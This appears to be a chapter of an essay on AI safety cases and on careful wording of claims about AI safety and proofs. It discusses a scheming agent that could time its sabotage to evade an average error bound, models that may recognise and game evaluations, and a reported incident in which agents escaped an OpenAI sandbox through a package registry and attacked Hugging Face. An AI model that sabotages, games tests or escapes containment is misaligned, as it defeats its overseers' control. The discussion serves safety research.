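Relying on human judges has a different weakness. Their random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones won't. For example, a dishonest prover might use a word in different senses in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only the last small question would find nothing wrong with it. The company would use a separately trained checker for the finished paper and accept the paper only if it passes several debates. But because copies of one model share blind spots, ten debates between them help much less than ten unrelated checks would.

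The last row of the table, which Buhl and colleagues call straightforward, requires a limit on errors within each run. Such a limit is harder to establish than an average. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad, and effective sabotage requires 40 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is 10, and if errors are independent, the chance of 40 or more is about one in a trillion. But if 0.1% is an average over many runs, a scheming agent could keep the same average by making 40 errors in every fourth run and none in the others. The chance of sabotage in a given run would then be 25%.

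Buhl and colleagues also give a version for losses of any size. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the delay before retraining, $T$ the number of decisions and $\varepsilon'$ the error rate that training leaves. Apart from a constant factor, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is at most

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T.$$

If $T$ becomes four times as large, the first term doubles and the second quadruples. Faster retraining reduces only the first term, so over a long deployment the guarantee depends mainly on how rare errors are and how much harm each could do. If a single action could be catastrophic, $\rho$ is enormous and the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues accept this and restrict the case to settings where a few bad actions do little damage.

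They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", so the sketch is more useful as a research plan than as assurance. It shows which parts of the argument are still missing, so researchers can choose one to work on.

### The Nimrod and its safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the danger, which came from fuel pipes close to a very hot air duct. He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork that would confirm this.

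The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage people to argue towards the conclusion they want. AI developers have strong reasons to do this, since they write the case themselves after spending a great deal on the model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term but not much of the practice. In established industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find hazards and reduce them. AI developers tend to write theirs after development to justify deploying a finished model, when a serious objection threatens the launch rather than leading to a design change.

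Defenders of the method reply that a good case includes a deliberate search for its own defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this search, together with counter-cases, to reduce confirmation bias. It probably does when the searchers want to find something, but a team writing another case like Nimrod's could fill in a list of defeaters as mechanically as the rest. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong. A more practical reply is to start the case before the decision is made, and to give one person the job of attacking it and another the power to stop the project.

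### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI adopted much of that reply in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026 during a pause in training its most capable models. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of scale, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

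*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The safety case documents must cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new finding, such as a security hole, undermines the case.

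OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had also required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This meets part of Feakins and colleagues' objection, because the company must now make its safety argument while it can still change the training. The dissent report is essentially a compulsory counter-case. However, the report's author and the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI and may share its hopes for the model, so they can make the same mistakes, as two similar monitors can.

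Outside assessors are less likely to make the same mistakes as the developer. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. How much such assessors add depends on what they can see and publish, and the reviews of Anthropic's reports show why both matter.

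### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes risk reports that have the structure of a safety case without the name. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* divides the argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it:

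- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment make it somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received makes it somewhat unlikely.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four. Combining several pieces of evidence can justify that, but only to the extent that they would not all mislead in the same way. If a model can recognise tests and behave well in them, the latest assessment could be wrong, and much of the reassurance from earlier models that passed similar tests could be misplaced. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic's analysis of threats is sufficient, the side-claim every such case needs.

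*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons, and disclosed that a gap in one of its misuse filters went unnoticed for eleven months. During those months, an argument that relied on the filter would have looked as strong as before.

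METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since October 2025, starting with a pilot report on sabotage. Its most instructive criticism concerns the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument, which relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before automating all of it.

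METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic's conclusion therefore seems to have been correct, although Anthropic hadn't shown that it was. Many mathematicians have likewise published true theorems with proofs that turned out to be wrong.

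One judgment in the August report was closer. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2".

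METR had access to the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An estimate that close to the threshold of two can't show whether the true value is above or below it.

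In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

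This is good evidence for outside review, since a reader of the public report couldn't have known how uncertain the private estimate was. It also shows how much a review depends on its terms. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. METR saw extensive private data for its larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but disclosed there that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but nobody outside the two organisations can check most of the reasoning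 behind those conclusions.

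## Stating a result that falls short of proof

When a claim leaves something out, readers have to guess, and they often assume the more favourable meaning. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" matched its private estimate, but a reader could easily have concluded that the threshold was a long way off. In October 2008, Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase, so readers had to guess what he thought someone could prove. MIRI's staff try to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because so many people took it for a guarantee.

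### Eight things to state

Suppose the company with the email gateway announces, "We have proved that our AI agent can't leak customer records," when its proof covers only the gateway. The table shows what the announcement should have included.

| What to state | What the company could write | What readers may assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Gateway build 3.1, as compiled for our server | The claim covers the agent itself, and next month's build |
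| Property | The gateway delivers only to addresses on the approved list | Records can't leak by any route |
| Inputs and duration | Any message up to 10 MB, for as long as we run this build | Larger messages are safe too |
| Assumptions | All email passes through the gateway, and only two named people can edit the list | The claim holds however anyone changes the network |
| Kind of evidence | A machine-checked proof for the gateway, and an engineer's inspection for the network | The proof covers the network settings |
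| Confidence | Very high for the proof, about 95% for the inspection | The whole claim is as certain as the proof |
| What nobody checked | Shared documents, and whether the list is up to date | Somebody checked these and found no problem |
| What would withdraw it | An email to an unlisted address, a route around the gateway, or a new build | The claim stands until the company retracts it |

A claim can be about the wrong system without anyone noticing. Tolmach and Klaus describe a formal model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The model stored votes in a set and kept out-of-date ones, whereas the real program overwrites each old vote with the new one. Someone could prove a theorem about that model and claim to have verified ZooKeeper, which behaves differently.

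Even experts can't always tell what kind of evidence supports a claim. In February 2026, a press release about a physics result from OpenAI described an equation as "verified analytically". Contributors to Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for Lean users, discussed whether this meant a machine-checked proof. One argued that physicists use the phrase for an ordinary mathematical derivation, and another was persuaded that the proof was probably in natural language. A sentence in the press release stating whether a proof checker had accepted the result would have answered their question.

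OpenAI worded another announcement that month more carefully. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) called the company's work on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge "proof attempts" and warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were likely to be correct but no longer believed in one it had been confident about. Because OpenAI had called them attempts, it could lower its confidence in one without retracting a theorem.

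Authors should state what evidence would make them withdraw a claim before anyone finds such evidence. Once it has been found, they have a motive to decide that the claim never covered that case.

### Goertzel's conjecture

Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, introduced a speculative paper on how an AI's goals might drift as it rewrites its own code. The paper contained equations, which can make speculation look like proof, so he gave readers a useful warning not to "be fooled into thinking I've proved anything there".

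In March 2010, Goertzel took up the problem again in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, which outlined the design he renamed GOLEM nine days later. He called a system "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. A friend had joked that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and nag it about its original goals. In GOLEM, the Goal Evaluator fills that outside role by scoring possible futures, including future states of the AI's own programs.

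The fixed master program, or Metaprogram, combines these scores with the Predictor's estimates of how likely each future is, and installs the candidate with the highest expected score. It can also replace the Predictor and the search program, or Searcher, with better versions. The fixed Tester checks each Predictor against the system's past. A candidate that would dismantle this arrangement should score badly, because preserving it is part of the goal.

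Goertzel thought one could "very likely prove" that the system would keep its architecture for "a long period of time" while pursuing its goal, if the Goal Evaluator worked and nobody tampered with the hardware. He called the idea a "vague conjecture", said he had not proved it, and invited others to work on a proof with him. This is a good statement by the standards of the checklist, because it specifies the design, the assumptions and the kind of evidence behind the claim. The weakest part is the property, since "a long period of time" could mean a year or a million years.

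The conjecture also seems to need a third assumption, that the Predictor is accurate about programs unlike any the system has run before. Suppose candidate A would certainly preserve the arrangement and has an 80% chance of achieving the rest of the goal. Candidate B has a 90% chance if the arrangement survives and no chance if it doesn't. The Predictor predicts a 1% chance that B will destroy the arrangement, so B scores about 89% and the Metaprogram installs it. If the real chance of destruction is 50%, B's actual chance of success is only 45%. The Tester could easily miss this error, because it compares predictions with past events and no earlier program could do what B can.

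In this example the Goal Evaluator works perfectly and no outsider touches the hardware. Reading the second assumption as also ruling out damage by the AI itself would make the theorem assume much of what it was supposed to prove. Readers can spot this problem because Goertzel stated the assumptions.

The post's title, which included "Theorem" (with a question mark) and "Provably Steadfast AGI", was less careful than its text. Goertzel also wrote that the theorem "can probably be proved". Eleven years later, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) still offered only "a sketch of a formal argument". It also distinguished a fixed GOLEM, whose basic parts never change, from an adaptive one, in which everything can change. The 2010 argument relied on fixed parts, so anyone making a claim about GOLEM now has to say which version they mean. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI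 Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel was still working "toward" a formally sound approach to preserving goals.

### OpenAI's catalogue of mathematics

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how to label a large collection of results with different kinds of evidence. Readers might have expected a Lean certificate for every argument, because OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had included them two months earlier. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* avoided that misreading by offering formal versions of "many of the proofs" and said more would follow as they became available. Kang and Kim report that the catalogue's notes also warned that some results without formal versions could have problems. The catalogue's list of formal statements was itself marked as unchecked.

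In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 problems. The catalogue listed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The repository kept a public history of these changes, so readers could check whether a result still stood.

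OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 were roughly 9% of those it tried. A reader who knew only about the successes would badly overestimate the model's chance of solving the next problem. Safety results should also include the number of attempts. If a developer tries ten safeguards and only one passes its test, the developer should mention the other nine when publishing the result, because one of ten may pass by luck.

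A proof can also depend on unconfirmed results. One paper in the catalogue proves that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. Anyone citing the paper at that point needed to mention that it depended on both.

Another paper, 199 pages long, proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. It has a Lean certificate, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function. A number theorist can therefore check that the theorem is the intended one without reading the whole paper.

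A week before the release, a group of mathematicians advising on AI had published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), after receiving more than 600 replies to a survey. The guidance recommends formalising proofs as far as possible. When that would take too long, developers should state the proof's status clearly, for example that it is formal except for standard results taken from the literature. They should also state how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve, and put the papers in a repository that records later changes. AI developers could follow nearly all of this advice when they publish safety results.

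### Titles that promise more than the text

Tegmark and Omohundro called their 2023 paper *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*. The abstract makes a narrower claim, that theirs is the only path which "guarantees" safe, controlled AGI. This leaves open that someone might control an AGI without a guarantee, which the title seems to rule out. The paper's definition of a "provably compliant system" is narrower still, requiring only that the system "provably meets certain formal specifications". A system that provably never prints the letter q would meet this definition whether or not it was safe.

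Many more people see a paper's title than read its definitions, so the title should use the narrower word where one exists, even if the paper states its definitions openly, as this one does. "Provably compliant systems" would have been just as short and would have prompted readers to ask what the systems comply with.

### Three claims rewritten

Nobody made the overstated claims below in these words, but people often make claims like them.

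The first concerns a theorem about an idealised agent. In *Goedel Machines*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that searches for proofs about itself and rewrites its code only when it has proved that doing so is worthwhile. The paper's subtitle promises "provably optimal self-improvements". A careless summary might be:

> Self-improving AI provably makes only the best possible changes to itself, so it will stay safe.

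A version that the theorem supports is:

One theorem concerns an idealised agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite has higher expected utility than continuing to search for another. If the agent's axioms correctly describe its hardware and surroundings, every rewrite it makes has this advantage. The theorem holds for any utility function that can be written formally, including a harmful one. It does not cover AI systems that test their changes instead of proving them worthwhile.

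The revised wording uses "an idealised agent" instead of "self-improving AI" because existing systems don't work this way. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) explains that practical systems use tests in place of the proofs, which are intractable. The revised wording also replaces "best possible" with a comparison to one alternative. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the theorem this way, calling a change "globally optimal" if making it now is better than letting the search continue. For example, if the proved rewrite is worth 10 and continuing the search is worth 9 on average, the rewrite counts as globally optimal, even if there is a rewrite worth 50 that the search would be unlikely to find.

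The revision adds a condition about the axioms, so readers can see that an error in the description of the hardware or the surroundings would undermine the conclusion. The revision also drops "It will stay safe", because an agent with a harmful utility function would get better at causing harm.

The second claim is about a test campaign:

> We have tested and validated our sandbox, so AI agents can't escape from it.

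OpenAI had tested and validated the environment from which its agents escaped in July. Kang and Kim add that the agents' way out, the package registry, was the only component with limited internet access, and that about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. With invented figures, a better claim about such a sandbox would be:

> Between 1 and 14 June, we made 3,000 independent attempts to escape from build 4.2, using the methods in the attached list. None succeeded. If future attempts resemble these, we are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 will succeed. We have no estimate of the success rate for an agent that invents new methods. We tested the package registry only as a way to download software. We will withdraw this statement if anything escapes, anyone finds a route out that we didn't test, or we change the build.

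The rewritten claim replaces "tested and validated" with a count, a date, a version and a list of methods, so that someone else can repeat the campaign. It replaces "can't escape" with a limit on the failure rate, based on the 3/n rule, and states the condition that makes the rule valid. It includes the sentence about new methods because an agent trying to escape will look for something outside the list. The next sentence shows a reviewer what to ask about. The phrase "only as a way to download software" could prompt a reviewer to ask what else the registry could do, though the rewritten claim would not itself have closed the hole in OpenAI's environment. The final sentence keeps people from relying on the June result after the sandbox changes.

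The third claim starts from the experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce faults in small models:

> AI can now solve alignment problems such as deception and sycophancy.

The results support this instead:

In August 2026, researchers reported that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had found training methods that reduced ten measurable faults in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The best method for each fault also improved the score on a test the agents had not seen. In single runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they did not cover faults for which nobody has a test.

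The revised claim replaces "AI" with a named model and "alignment problems" with ten measurable faults in models of a stated size. It also replaces "solve" with "reduce" and gives a figure for the reduction, because most of the measured sycophancy remained. The unseen tests belong in the claim because they are good evidence that the agents had not merely learned to pass one test. The last two sentences prevent readers from extending the result to later versions of the models or to unknown faults. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* similarly states that benchmark gains by agents that rewrite their own code "do not by themselves establish safety".

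This rewrite needs a different withdrawal condition from the one for the sandbox. It claims only that the methods worked in these experiments, so an error in the scoring would refute it, but the methods' failure on a new model would not.

### Hedging until nothing is left

An author trying to avoid overstatement can easily hedge too much. In his 2008 abstract, Goertzel wrote that his analysis "does intuitively suggest" that important goals "might plausibly be preserved". That sentence would still be true if every AI ever built lost its goals. Similarly, he argued in *GOLEM* (2014) that the design "may be capable of preserving its initial goals". The conjecture in the 2010 blog post is more useful, although he called it vague, because it states what will happen under two conditions. A system that met both conditions and still lost its architecture would disprove it.

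AI developers can hide behind hedges in the same way. The sentence "Our evaluations suggest that the model may be broadly safe in many contexts, although some risk may remain" is consistent with anything the model could do. A reader can check for this by asking the author what finding would make the sentence false. If there isn't one, the author should replace the hedges with a number, a condition or a plain "we don't know".

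A long list of limitations can also hide the most important one. The email company could warn its customers about bugs in the proof checker, cosmic rays and forty other unlikely problems. If nobody has updated the approved list for a year, the company should say that first.

### Whether to publish a sketch

Publishing a sketch can bring useful criticism before a proof is finished. Within days of Goertzel publishing his design, Abram Demski, who later co-wrote the work on trust between agents, asked whether the Goal Evaluator could be a narrow AI, meaning one without broad abilities. Goertzel had hoped so, because otherwise a second AGI would have to evaluate the first, and a third the second. According to *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, the exchange led him to change the design so that the Searcher would look for programs that give nearly the same scores as the basic evaluator but run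 much faster. In the same few days, another reader objected that the first thing to prove about such an AI is that it won't "wirehead" itself, which means tampering with its own source of reward. Goertzel replied that proving that the architecture stays fixed would cover this.

An author who mentions a proof without publishing it gets much less help from readers. In the same post, Goertzel wrote that he had sketched some proofs in the margins of a book of Henry James stories and wasn't sure when he would type them up. Readers could be encouraged that the proofs existed, but they couldn't check them for mistakes.

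The main argument against publishing is that qualifications get lost. The first person to cite a "sketch of a formal argument" may describe it accurately, the next may call it a formal argument, and a third may write that somebody has proved the result. A name like "Chinese Parent Theorem" makes this more likely. If the sketch is wrong, its author can correct the original but not all the work others have built on it.

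Better publishing systems would help. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians there that October, recommends linked and curated repositories, a wider range of publication formats, and formal proof as a supplement to existing practice. A linked repository could show the current status of everything a result depends on, so readers would see at once if an author had withdrawn a sketch it relied on.

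The case for publishing seems stronger, as long as nobody uses the sketch to justify deploying a system. A bad sketch in mathematics mostly wastes other people's time, but in safety someone may rely on it to release a model and will probably learn of the mistake only when something goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's work on debate is a good example. It has "sketch" in its title, labels the open problems in its argument, and leaves the evidence for exploration hacking blank.
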